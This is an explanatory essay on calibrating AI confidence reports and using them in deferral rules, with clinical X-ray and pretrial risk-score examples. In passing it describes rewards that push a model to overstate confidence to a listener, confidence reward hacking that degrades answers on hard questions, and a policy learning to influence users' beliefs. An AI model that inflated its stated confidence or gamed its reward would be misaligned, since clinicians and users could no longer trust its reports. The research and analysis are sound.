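Two methods from 2024 reward the model for what a listener or reader concludes. In the first, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, had one language model answer trivia questions and another play a listener who accepts or rejects each answer. They hid the answer itself from the listener, which had to judge by how confident the response sounded. The listener gave a probability of acceptance, and the researchers counted anything above 0.66 as accepted, that being the median in their training data. They then ranked the outcomes:

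right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted

Training made the model more likely to give the higher-ranked of two responses to the same question. In a test, human listeners accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model, with no significant drop in the number of right answers they accepted. The model hedged and said "I don't know" more often when it was likely to be wrong, and it sounded more authoritative and gave more detail when it was right.

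This is a good result for users, but the reward does not make an honest report the best one. The reward depends on which side of 0.66 the listener falls, so if the listener accepts the answer either way, claiming 70% confidence earns as much as claiming 99%. The ranking has no numerical values, but suppose the two best outcomes are worth 1, a rejected right answer 0.5 and an accepted wrong one 0. The model then gets more reward on average from acceptance than rejection whenever the answer has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. If the listener only accepts answers that sound 90% sure, the model earns more by sounding 90% sure of a 70% answer, so training with that listener teaches it to overstate its confidence.

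The second method, from *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), scores a reader's forecast. The model writes a paragraph, such as a clinical note. A reader then uses it to answer a related question by assigning a probability to each possible answer. During training, another model acts as the reader. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer. To give the model a starting point, the researchers sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another model summarise them, expressing confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. After training, Llama 2 7B was significantly better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy alone, and about as accurate.

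Because the logarithmic score is proper, the model earns the highest average reward when its paragraph leaves the reader believing the true probability. If the reader takes figures at face value, the model does this by stating that probability. But Band and colleagues define calibration relative to a particular reader, and some readers discount what they read. Suppose only two diagnoses are possible, the true probability of the reported one is 70%, and the reader is the user from the earlier section who treats a displayed 86% as 70%. If the model writes 70%, she believes 46%, and the reward averages −0.73. If it writes 86%, she believes 70%, and the reward averages −0.61. The reward therefore favors overstating the probability to her, and the same paragraph would mislead a colleague who takes figures at face value.

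Several later methods score the stated confidence directly against the facts. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does so without reinforcement learning. Before a model prints a confidence figure, it assigns a probability to each figure it might print. ConfTuner averages the Brier penalty over those figures, weighted by their probabilities, and adjusts the model to reduce the average. If a model with a true 70% chance of being right is equally likely to print 60% or 80%, its expected penalty is 0.22, compared with 0.21 if it always prints 70%. With a Llama model, this method reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.48 to 0.04, while LACIE, retrained on the same questions, reached 0.30. With a Qwen model, the error fell only from 0.63 to 0.42. The comparison with LACIE is a little unfair because LACIE was designed to change how confident a whole response sounds.

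Direct scoring now extends to longer and less certain answers. Tan and colleagues' LoVeC (2026) attaches a confidence figure to each sentence of a long text and scores that figure on whether the sentence is factually correct. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list several answers with a confidence for each, and apply the Brier penalty to every one. One sample response gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On a medical diagnosis task, sets of three answers contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 when the researchers sampled a single-answer model three times. However, the first diagnosis listed was correct less often, at 43% compared with 55%.

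LACIE addresses how certain an answer sounds, which scoring a number leaves out. An answer can sound certain even when the confidence reported beside it is 70%, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found models inventing personal memories that made wrong answers more convincing. Developers who score only the number would need another way to keep the wording plain.

### Correcting the number without retraining the model

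Developers can also leave the model alone and correct its figures afterwards. They collect cases with known answers and fit a curve that maps stated confidence to the actual success rate. A common choice, Platt scaling, uses the same formula that Vodrahalli and colleagues used for inflation, with a slope α and a shift β on the log-odds scale. If a model is right on 70% of the findings it marks 90%, then α = 1 and β = −1.35 turn the 90% into 70%. Developers choose α and β to match the success rate of the answers in recalibration, and to improve what users do in inflation. An auditor can't tell from the formula which of these the developers did, and needs to see the data and the target they used.

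Recalibration can't add information that the original confidence figures lack. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model in the HotpotQA experiment had a ranking score of 0.50, so its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration would give every answer a confidence of roughly 63%, like the calibrated but useless model described earlier.

A separate confidence classifier, a second model that reads the question and the first model's answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right, can do better. Damani and colleagues trained one from the same seven-billion-parameter model. On HotpotQA it came close to the Brier-penalty model, with a calibration error of 0.07 compared with 0.03. On mathematics both had a calibration error of 0.10, but the classifier ranked answers better, with a ranking score of 0.78 compared with 0.67. A version that needs less compute,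 a linear formula applied to the first model's internal activity, had a calibration error of 0.10 on HotpotQA but a ranking score of only 0.55.

The classifier has to run alongside the first model, which takes a lot of extra computing. But because it doesn't write the answers, training can't raise its score by making them worse. A hospital could also have a different team train and maintain it. Its weakness is again unfamiliar material. Lee and Lee tested a separate estimator with two Qwen models, and on unfamiliar tasks its ranking scores were 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than chance.

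### Checks before release

A proper scoring rule in training is a reason to expect an honest report, and the developers still have to check that they got one. The basic check is a reliability table, which lists how often answers were right at each level of stated confidence. Here is an invented example for 1,000 X-ray findings:

| Stated confidence | Findings | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
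| 95% | 400 | 376 | 94% |
| 85% | 300 | 252 | 84% |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| 55% | 100 | 56 | 56% |

The calibration error is 0.008, which looks excellent. Suppose, though, that the 70% row contains 100 findings from portable machines on the wards and 100 from the fixed machine in the radiology department. If 55 of the portable findings and 85 of the fixed ones were correct, the accuracy for the row would still be exactly 70%. A clinician on the wards who relied on that figure would be overconfident in the AI, and a colleague in the department would be underconfident.

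The developers therefore need a separate table for each group of cases that matters to users, such as each machine, hospital, condition and type of patient. This takes a lot of data. If the true success rate is 70%, the rate measured from 100 findings will usually be within nine points of it, and the rate from 20 findings within about 20 points. Getting within five points takes roughly 320 findings at that confidence level in a single group. A hospital without that many should say that it has not established calibration for the group.

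Calibration error alone can also be misleading. Damani and colleagues describe a test of common-sense questions on which every method was right about 90% of the time. The ordinarily trained model reported between 85% and 100% confidence on everything, so it looked well calibrated by coincidence. Across the unfamiliar tasks as a whole, the answers it marked between 80% and 90% were right only about 30% of the time. The developers should report accuracy and ranking alongside calibration error, and test on both easy and hard material.

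To detect confidence reward hacking, developers can compare the model with one trained only to give right answers, separately for easy and hard questions. The damage is concentrated in the hard questions, so the overall average can hide it. Developers should also read some of the answers. In a few runs by Tan and colleagues, average confidence stayed near 10% for hundreds of training steps while accuracy improved, even under a sound reward. The model had probably used a 0-to-10 scale instead of the 0-to-100 scale, since its written analysis often expressed high confidence in the same answer. The problem mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

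Finally, the developers need to test on shifted data, meaning cases that differ from the training cases in the ways that real use will. They can hold back a whole hospital or a whole year of records from training and use those to build the reliability table. The error of about 0.2 on unfamiliar tasks suggests how much this could matter, although moving from HotpotQA to mathematics is a bigger change than moving between two hospitals. Checking also has to continue after release. When a hospital buys a new scanner, it can't rely on its old reliability table to interpret a printed 70% for that scanner's images, so it has to collect checked findings again.

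## Setting thresholds and deferral rules from an honest report

Once a hospital has good reason to believe that 70% means 70%, it can work out what to do with a finding from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has fluid around the lung. If clinicians order a follow-up scan, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that they have raised a false alarm, at a cost of *C*_FP. If they do nothing, there is a chance of *p* that they have missed an illness, at a cost of *C*_FN. Following up is cheaper on average when *p* · *C*_FN is greater than (1 − *p*) · *C*_FP, which rearranges to

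*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

Suppose one clinic treats frail patients and counts a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. Its threshold for ordering a scan is a fluid probability of 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.10. A second clinic counts a miss as four times as bad, so its threshold is 0.20. If the AI reports "no fluid" with 85% confidence, the chance of fluid is 15%, so only the first clinic should order the scan. Scanning 100 such patients would produce 85 false alarms at either clinic. Scanning none of them would produce 15 misses, which are as bad as 135 false alarms for the first clinic but only 60 for the second.

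The inflation in the earlier worked example adds 1 to the log-odds of the AI's favoured answer. Here, it would make the display show 94% for "no fluid", leaving a 6% chance of fluid, and the first clinic would stop scanning patients it ought to scan. A designer could instead show a 25% chance of fluid to get hesitant staff at the first clinic to scan, but the second clinic would then order scans it doesn't want. An altered figure could suit both clinics only if their staff misread probabilities in the same way and the alteration cancelled the misreading. The honest 15% suits both, provided each clinic applies its own threshold.

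Developers can also use the formula to see where to check calibration most carefully. The first clinic needs accurate figures around 10%, and the second around 20%. If findings marked 70% turn out to be right 75% of the time, neither clinic makes worse decisions about scans.

### Declining to answer

An AI aid can also decline to answer. In 1970, Chow worked out when a recognition program should do so. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of *d*, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so the program should answer only when *p* is greater than 1 − *d*. The radiology committee in the opening example required a second reading below 80%. By Chow's rule, that threshold makes sense if a second reading is a fifth as bad as a wrong finding, a judgement that staff can dispute.

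Kalai and colleagues express the same idea as a marking scheme for a quiz, which Tan and colleagues describe. The examiner announces a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*). At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3, and at 90% it is 9. The expected reward for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t* / (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* exceeds *t*, so a test-taker who knows her own chances answers above the threshold and declines below it. Chow's rule with *d* = 0.25 gives the same result, because compared with declining, a right answer lowers the loss by 0.25 and a wrong one raises it by 0.75, the same ratio of 1 to 3.

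### One report for every threshold

Training a model on this quiz with *t* fixed at 80% would build one clinic's threshold into the model. It would also do little to make the model's confidence reports precise. For an answer with a 90% chance of being right, any report above 80%, whether 81% or 99%, leads to the same action and the same reward.

Scoring the model on many thresholds at once removes that slack. Imagine a large number of users, each with a personal threshold *t*, who follow the AI's answer if its reported confidence *c* is above *t*. Each user who follows it gains 1 if the answer is right and loses *t* / (1 − *t*) if it is wrong. Let *w*(*t*) be the weight the developer gives to users with threshold *t*. Adding up over everyone who follows the answer gives the model's reward:

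Right answer: ∫₀ᶜ *w*(*t*) d*t*

Wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ *w*(*t*) · *t* / (1 − *t*) d*t*

Tan and colleagues prove that this is a proper scoring rule for any continuous, nonnegative weighting with a finite total, and that the true probability is the only best report if every threshold has some weight. An answer with a 70% chance of being right shows why. If the model reports 90%, users with thresholds between 70% and 90% follow an answer that isn't good enough for them. If it reports 50%, users with thresholds between 50% and 70% pass up an answer they should have taken. A report of 70% leads every user, including the two clinics, to the right choice.

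The Brier reward from the previous section is one of these sums. With *w*(*t*) = 2(1 − *t*), the reward is 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one, as Damani and colleagues define it. The 0.04 that the model loses on average by reporting 90% instead of 70% is the total loss to users with thresholds between those two values. Equal weight on every threshold gives the hybrid reward that did badly on one set of mathematics questions. Tan and colleagues also show the converse, that any reward that removes the incentive to fail on purpose can be written as a sum of this kind plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers, with the amount for right answers at least as large as the amount for wrong ones.

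A proper scoring rule therefore also measures how useful a report is to people who disagree about how bad mistakes are. The developer does not need to know their thresholds.

### Deferring to whoever is more likely to be right

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining, regardless of who takes the case next. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) points out that methods of this kind ignore how accurate the human expert is. A deferral rule takes the expert's accuracy into account. If all errors are equally bad and using the expert's time carries no penalty, the best rule sends a case to the expert when the expert is more likely than the AI to be right.

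In this invented example with 1,000 findings, the AI's confidence is exactly calibrated, and the hospital has measured how often its clinicians are right at each confidence level when they work alone.

| AI confidence | Findings | AI correct | Clinicians' accuracy | Clinicians correct | Who decides | Correct under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 82% | 328 | AI | 380 |
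| 85% | 300 | 255 | 78% | 234 | AI | 255 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 76% | 152 | Clinician | 152 |
| 55% | 100 | 55 | 66% | 66 | Clinician | 66 |
| Total | 1,000 | 830 | 78.0% | 780 | | 853 |

The AI alone is right on 83.0% of the findings and the clinicians alone on 78.0%. The rule reaches 85.3%, and clinicians read only 300 findings. Both are less accurate on the lower rows, but the AI's accuracy falls faster.

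Thresholds chosen without the clinicians' figures do worse. If the hospital deferred only findings with confidence below 60%, 84.1% of findings would be correct. If it deferred everything below 90%, 83.2% would be correct and the clinicians' workload would double. A committee can also account for clinicians' time by requiring each clinician's reading to add at least 0.08 correct findings. The AI then handles the 70% row, where a clinician adds 0.06, and only the 55% row goes to clinicians.

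Inflated confidence would cancel the gain. The same shift of 1 on the log-odds scale turns 70% into 86% and 55% into 77%, both above the clinicians' accuracy in those rows. A rule that trusted these figures would never defer, and the team would be back at 83.0%.

The clinicians' accuracy is also an estimate. If the hospital measured it on 200 findings in the 70% row, a result of 76% could easily be off by six points, which is the whole difference between the clinicians and the AI in that row. The case for deferring findings in the 55% row is stronger because the difference is larger, but the estimate is rougher because it is based on only 100 findings.

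Researchers call training such rules "learning to defer". In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added a measure of the model's uncertainty to an earlier method. When detecting fluid around the lung on chest X-rays, both methods reached 0.96 on the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The earlier method needed to defer 69% of patients to reach that score, while the new one needed to defer 36%.

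### A rule fitted on top of an unchanged model

Many methods train the diagnostic model and the deferral rule together. A hospital usually can't do that, because regulators and manufacturers often require a medical AI system to stay unchanged after approval. Dvijotham and colleagues built CoDoC, which doesn't change the diagnostic model. It uses only the model's confidence score for an image to decide whether to use the model's answer or send the image to clinicians.

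To fit the rule, the researchers need past cases that include the model's score, the clinicians' conclusion, and the true diagnosis. CoDoC estimates how much better or worse the clinicians do than the model at each score, and defers to them where they do better. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much weight it gives to catching illness (sensitivity) compared with clearing healthy people (specificity). A committee would choose this setting based on how harmful it considers missed illnesses compared with false alarms.

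A simpler method searches for the cut-offs that would have worked best on past cases. With few cases, many cut-offs tie, and there is no way to tell from the data which will work on new patients. CoDoC avoids this by smoothing the estimates across neighbouring scores. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large sets of cases, but CoDoC did better with fewer than about 1,000.

The largest breast-screening test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In England, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

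| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% |

When it deferred to the full double-reading process, CoDoC found slightly more cancers than double reading alone and cut false alarms from 39 to 31 per 1,000 healthy women. Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The paper's abstract reports a 25% reduction in false alarms, but these rates imply about 20%. When CoDoC deferred to the first reader instead, its higher sensitivity came with 21 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women than the AI alone produced. The researchers still counted specificity as no worse because they had allowed a margin of five percentage points.

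CoDoC also did well on American mammograms with a different manufacturer's model. It matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, and halved the number of readings. But that test set had only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered sensitivity by about three points.

The tuberculosis results show when deferral can't help. The researchers tested five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, and all five were better overall than the radiologists. Deferral raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the systems but added nothing for the two best. Even with the unfair advantage of up to ten separate deferral ranges fitted to the test cases themselves, the rule barely improved on those two systems, so no rule based on their confidence scores alone could have done much better. If their results were set out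 in the 1,000-case table, the radiologists would be ahead in hardly any row.

Keeping the rule separate also helped when a model was used in a new setting. One of the breast-screening models was less accurate on images from a new American hospital. The researchers refitted only the deferral rule, using local cases. The combined system then beat both the model and the hospital's readers, and clinicians read fewer than half the cases.

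CoDoC doesn't need calibrated scores because it learns from past cases how each score relates to accuracy. If a model's scores were all inflated by the same formula, CoDoC would learn much the same rule. But an honest report lets a committee set a threshold by weighing the consequences of relying on the AI against those of deferring, before it has collected any clinicians' answers. It also removes the risk that a manufacturer later changes its inflation formula and breaks the rule without anyone noticing.

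All of these tests used old records. The clinicians had made their diagnoses without knowing that an AI had passed the case to them, and the tests did not measure whether that knowledge changes how they read. Google funded the study and employed many of the researchers. The idea has since been applied to other conditions. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar system for grading liver scarring, where radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early scarring. The system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

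### Information that only the person has

In the 1,000-case table, the AI keeps all 300 findings in the 85% row because clinicians are right on only 78% of them. But suppose the clinician remembers an earlier scan for 100 of those patients and is right on 96% of them, while she is right on 69% of the other 200, which still averages 78%. If the AI is right on 85% of both groups, sending her those 100 cases would add 11 correct findings and raise accuracy across all 1,000 cases to 86.4%. A rule that uses only the AI's confidence can't distinguish those 100 cases from the other 200.

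Nalisnick and colleagues prove more generally that a deferral rule is as accurate as possible only if its estimates are fine-grained enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the AI is better. Calibration on average is not enough, and the more specialised the person's skill, the finer the estimates must be. If the person's advantage depends on information the system never receives, some loss is unavoidable unless that information never changes who is more likely to be right.

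A hospital can reduce the loss by recording whether an earlier scan exists and splitting the row accordingly. But if the system had all the clinician's information, the model could use it too, and there might be no reason to involve her. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest collecting the missing information only for cases near the boundary, where it could change who decides. They also advise giving the deferral rule the model's confidence as an input, which many existing methods leave out but a separated system already includes.

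Private information causes trouble even without deferral, when the clinician simply reads the AI's figure. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argued in 2023 that a calibrated report may then stop a sensible user from making the best decisions. Suppose the AI marks 100 findings at 60%, and 60 of them are correct. The clinician doubts half of them and is confident about the other half, perhaps because skin folds, which can look like fluid, tend to make her confident. Of the 50 findings she doubts, 40 are correct, compared with only 20 of the 50 she is confident about. She should therefore accept the findings she doubts and reject the ones she is confident about, but no reasonable person would do that when the AI's figure is the same for both.

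The researchers measure this problem as an alignment error. Let *a* be the AI's confidence, *h* the person's own confidence, and *Y* = 1 a correct finding. The maximum alignment error is the largest value of

P(*Y* = 1 | *a*, *h*) − P(*Y* = 1 | *a*′, *h*′)

over all pairs of situations in which *a* ≤ *a*′ and *h* ≤ *h*′. It is positive when a finding that both parties rate lower, or no higher, is in fact more likely to be correct. In the example it is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. Their remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. The system would show the clinician 80% when she is doubtful and 40% when she is sure, and she could then follow the figures.

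The card game from the earlier section tested this argument. Three groups played with the same calibrated AI. One group saw an unbiased selection of cards, and the other two saw selections biased towards or away from the AI's confidence. The maximum alignment error was 0.06 in the best-aligned group and 0.20 in the worst. Players in the two better-aligned groups corrected a suboptimal first guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the worst-aligned group. The worst-aligned group also had the lowest measured calibration error of the three, so checking calibration would not have revealed its poor alignment.

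The reason for this result is less certain than the result itself. The theory concerns the best score a sensible user could reach, which was almost the same in every group. The players differed mainly in how far they fell short of that score. Misalignment may have made it harder for them to learn when to trust the AI, an effect the theory does not cover. The multicalibration described earlier, which produced a gain of about two points, lowered the maximum alignment error only from 0.20 in the worst group to 0.12. The researchers suggest that finer recalibration with more data would help more.

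A figure adjusted to the user's confidence is still an honest probability, since it is the share of findings that are correct in similar cases where the clinician is equally confident. Developers can score it in the usual way, but two clinicians may see different figures for the same image.

### Two calibrated opinions can combine badly

Even when the AI and the clinician are both calibrated, no fixed formula for combining their confidence figures is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worse of the two, unless it always follows the same one. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) that establishes this for two or more calibrated predictors.

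An invented set of 450 findings shows how this can happen. The first two columns give each party's probability that fluid is present.

| AI | Clinician | Findings | Fluid present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 180 | 180 |
| 90% | 20% | 20 | 0 |
| 80% | 90% | 180 | 180 |
| 20% | 90% | 20 | 0 |
| 80% | 80% | 45 | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 5 | 5 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. For example, when the AI reports 90%, fluid is present in 180 of 200 patients. Each alone is right on 380 findings, or 84.4%. Following whoever is more confident gets only 360 right, or 80.0%, because the less confident one is correct whenever the two disagree. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result.

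A rule fitted to these records would do much better. When the AI reports 90%, the clinician is always right, so those 200 cases should go to her. The AI can keep the rest, for a total of 400 correct, or 88.9%. The best rule here defers the AI's most confident answers, which the hospital couldn't work out from the confidence figures alone. The theorem is therefore a reason to measure how the AI and the clinicians perform on the same cases before choosing a rule. It still allows a gain on a population that the hospital has measured, though the gain may disappear if the population changes.

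Nalisnick and colleagues also found a case in which honest confidence reports gave worse results. They combined an image classifier with 28,997 classifications by 145 people, using a formula that assumes the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When they varied the classifier's calibration, the combination was most accurate at a calibration error of 0.22, and several better-calibrated versions did worse. The person and the AI were looking at the same image, so the formula counted the same evidence twice. In a second test, on skin lesions, the AI used the image and a simulated person used only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. The best-calibrated AI gave the best results in that test. A distorted report can thus make up for a faulty formula, much as inflated confidence can make up for users who give advice too little weight. However, the hospital can correct the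 formula instead of changing the report.

The amount of evidence the person and the AI share can matter as much as their accuracy. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a user who adds the AI's evidence to her own. In the 1,000-case table, the person is right 78% of the time and the AI 83%. With those totals, the paper's formula gives the pair 89% accuracy if they share no evidence and she gives both full weight, which is better than the deferral rule. If she already has 60% of the AI's evidence and doesn't realise it, the pair reaches 82.5%, slightly worse than the AI alone. Even a perfect reasoner would get only about 83% in that case.

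The model also implies that a user who counts shared evidence twice can be more accurate if she discounts the AI somewhat, so a rule that urged her to trust it fully could do harm. Kong and colleagues applied the model to 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. Assistance raised accuracy by 21 points, but people gave the AI only about a quarter of the ideal weight. In a simulation, setting trust to the best level added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o, the stronger model, and almost nothing with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. GPT-4o alone was still more accurate than people using it. The researchers recommend withholding an AI that is too weak, showing users one in the middle range, and letting a strong enough one decide alone.

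A threshold that suits today's model may also be wrong next year. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) treats the AI's evidence, recommendation and stated confidence as three separate outputs. The organisation then decides how much weight to give the recommendation against an independently checked alternative, and revises that weight as the AI's record develops. In simulations, this policy did better overall than a fixed confidence threshold and four other rules, most clearly when the AI's quality was changing. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly fell back on the checked alternative did best. The tests used synthetic data and replayed financial markets, so they are weak evidence about clinics. Dixon also argues that trust should rest mainly on outside validation and less on the AI's stated confidence. A hospital can apply this by keeping its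 reliability table and its clinicians' accuracy figures up to date, and refitting the rule when either changes.

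## Deciding who controls the rule and what its label says

Each threshold in the previous section depended on how much worse someone considered a missed illness than a false alarm. In the examples, a hospital committee made that judgement. The model's developer or each clinician could make it instead, or software could learn a threshold from past cases. US courts have tried an arrangement in which a national tool supplies risk scores and local officials write the rule.

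### A national score and a local rule

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the person may go home until trial, and on what conditions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that informs this decision. The PSA uses nine facts about the person's age and criminal history, mainly past convictions and missed court dates. It combines them, using weights calculated from past cases, into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. The calculation does not use race or gender.

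The scores don't include a recommendation for the judge, so each area writes its own Release Conditions Matrix. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains how. APPR (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research) is a national initiative that supports courts using the PSA. The matrix is usually written by a local team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, jail and court staff, and people who work with victims. They draw a grid with one score along each axis and choose a release level for every box. A second table lists the conditions at each level, from court-date reminders for everyone to regular check-ins for people with high scores.

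A PSA score is not a calibrated probability, though. Where researchers developed and tested the tool, about 90% of people with the lowest scores came to court and stayed out of trouble. A county that adopts the PSA doesn't know its own rate until it has used the scores and counted the results. APPR therefore advises the team to check outcomes regularly and revise the matrix.

Even a calibrated probability would not be enough to fill in the grid, because the team also needs to know whether a condition works. Let *p* be the chance that a person will miss court or commit a crime, *e* the share of such failures that monitoring prevents, *F* the harm of a failure, and *C* the burden of monitoring one person. Monitoring is worthwhile when

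*p* · *e* · *F* > *C*

Suppose monitoring prevents a fifth of failures. For someone with a 10% chance of failing, it is worthwhile only if a failure is more than 50 times as bad as the burden of monitoring. For someone with a 40% chance, a failure needs to be only more than 12.5 times as bad. APPR cites two studies in which monitoring low-risk people had no effect or made their results worse. In that case, monitoring them prevents no failures or causes more, so it can't be justified however bad a failure is.

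### Disputes over the scores and the matrix

Some critics reject the scores altogether. When a Utah court committee reviewed the PSA in October 2021, its agenda included both a case against risk assessment instruments by the advocacy group Pretrial Justice Institute and an open letter to the institute (Utah Courts, 2021). APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* defends the tool as one part of a wider reform that moves courts away from jail and cash bail.

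Other disagreements concern the matrix. A person accused of a first-degree violent crime who has no criminal record gets very low scores, so the matrix alone would attach few conditions to release. Many teams add exceptions for serious charges. The Davis County matrix, from Utah Courts, allows stricter conditions for violent offences. Mesa County, Colorado, whose sample matrix appears in Bureau of Justice Assistance guidance, builds the seriousness of the charge into the matrix itself. APPR accepts some exceptions but warns that too many would overshadow the rule.

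Teams also have to decide which actions the matrix may suggest. APPR's *Promoting Success* says the matrix should never include detention, which APPR believes requires a hearing and a legal decision by a judge. APPR's sample matrices also leave out cash bail, because research has not shown that it helps and because it invites constitutional challenges. However, the local rule in Dane County, Wisconsin, recommended cash bail for some people.

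Imai and colleagues ran a trial there in which staff gave the judge the scores and the recommendation only when the case number ended in an even digit. In the first 1,891 cases, judges released people without cash bail about equally often with the PSA (705 of 948 cases) and without it (705 of 943). The researchers also calculated which decisions would be best under different views of the harm involved. On this preliminary data, the recommendations looked unnecessarily harsh unless the county considered new crimes and missed court dates very harmful. A county that accepts this criticism can rewrite its matrix without changing the scores.

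### Four possible owners of the threshold

The same choice arises for an X-ray aid. The table shows who would pay for a badly chosen threshold and who could change it.

| Who holds the threshold | Who bears the cost of error | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Patients and the hospital; the developer through lost sales or lawsuits | The developer, for all its customers at once |
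| Hospital | Patients; the hospital through complaints, legal claims and wasted staff time | A committee, for its own site |
| Individual clinician | Patients; the clinician through blame | Each clinician, case by case |
| Learned policy | Patients and the hospital | Whoever sets the policy's goal and approves its updates |

Patients bear much of the harm in every row, but none of the four holders is a patient. The court teams partly address this by including defence lawyers and people who work with victims. A hospital committee could include patients.

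A developer can see how its model performs at many hospitals and could test one threshold thoroughly. But the two clinics in the earlier example needed thresholds of 10% and 20% for the same model, and the developer is in no position to decide how bad a missed illness is for either of them. The developer also earns more when customers use its product more, so it has a motive to set thresholds that favour relying on the AI.

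A clinician knows things about the patient that neither the developer nor a committee can know. But if all clinicians chose their own thresholds, a patient's care would depend on who was on shift. Fear of blame can also distort a personal threshold. McKay points out that in decisions such as bail and lending, mistakes become visible only after a lenient choice. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the error is visible, but nobody can tell whether a person held in jail would have returned to court.

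Suppose a county considers a new crime four times as bad as needless detention. By the earlier formula, its threshold for detention is 20%. A judge who fears blame might treat the crime as eight times as bad, which lowers the threshold to about 11%. People with risks between 11% and 20% then stay in jail, even though the county's values call for releasing them. A judge who follows an official rule can face less blame, which is how Albright explains the change in Kentucky's bail decisions.

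A hospital knows its own patients, staffing and past results, and anyone who disagrees with the threshold can raise it with a named committee. The committee may still put the hospital's interests ahead of the patients', for example by lowering the threshold to save on second readings. Institutions can also use recommendations to treat people harshly as easily as leniently, and McKay notes that in one setting new recommendations increased immigration detention.

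Software can find rules that a committee would miss, such as the one in the earlier set of 450 findings that sent the AI's most confident answers to the clinician. But a learned policy optimises whatever goal someone gives it, so a person still has to decide how bad each kind of error is. The records it learns from may also be incomplete. Court records, for example, can't show what a jailed person would have done if released. And if the policy's goal depends on what users decide, it may learn to influence what they believe.

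In most hospitals, the committee seems best placed to control the rule. The developer would supply the reliability tables, and clinicians could still override the rule for a particular patient. Learning software can propose a new threshold, but the threshold takes effect only when the committee approves and dates it.

### What the label should say

A clinician might read "recommended" as a sign that someone has found more evidence about her patient. APPR tries to prevent this kind of misreading by calling the conditions in a matrix "presumptive" and rejecting the word "recommendations". "Presumptive" means that local officials consider these conditions typical for people with such scores, without any other information. A matrix from California Courts (2024) for a different risk tool opens by naming its users and the decisions that the scores may inform. It also explains why detention is not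 in the matrix.

A good label for the X-ray rule could read:

> **Probability that this finding is correct: 70%**
>
> **Department rule: findings below 80% get a second reading.**
> This is a rule about what to do, not another opinion about this patient.
> The threshold is 80% because the department considers a second reading one fifth as bad as a wrong finding.
> Author: radiology quality committee, 1 September 2026. Next review: 1 March 2027.
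> You can report without a second reading by pressing "Override" and giving a reason. This will not change the probability.

She can see from the reason what she would be disagreeing with. If a wrong finding would be unusually harmful for this patient, she can see that the rule is too lax and ask for a second reading even at 85%. Clinicians' reasons for overriding the rule also help the committee. The Utah agenda has an item comparing the "as-designed" and "as-used" versions of a different matrix, which concerns defendants' ability to pay. A hospital that records overrides can make the same comparison.

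Now suppose that the committee has lowered the threshold to 65% because second readings were taking up too much time. The same finding could carry this label:

> **Recommended: report this finding.**
> It meets the department's confidence standard. Findings that meet the standard are correct 85% of the time.
> Radiologists may override any recommendation.

The label is accurate. In the reliability table from the earlier section, 900 findings had confidence above 65%, and 768 of them, or 85%, were correct. But that group includes all the findings marked 85% and 95%, and findings marked 70%, like this one, were correct only 70% of the time. A clinician who applies the 85% to her patient would be about as overconfident as if she had seen the inflated display of 86%. To prevent this, a hospital could forbid any success rate in the rule's label except the one for findings with the same confidence.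 The phrase "confidence standard" also hides that the committee was trying to save time.

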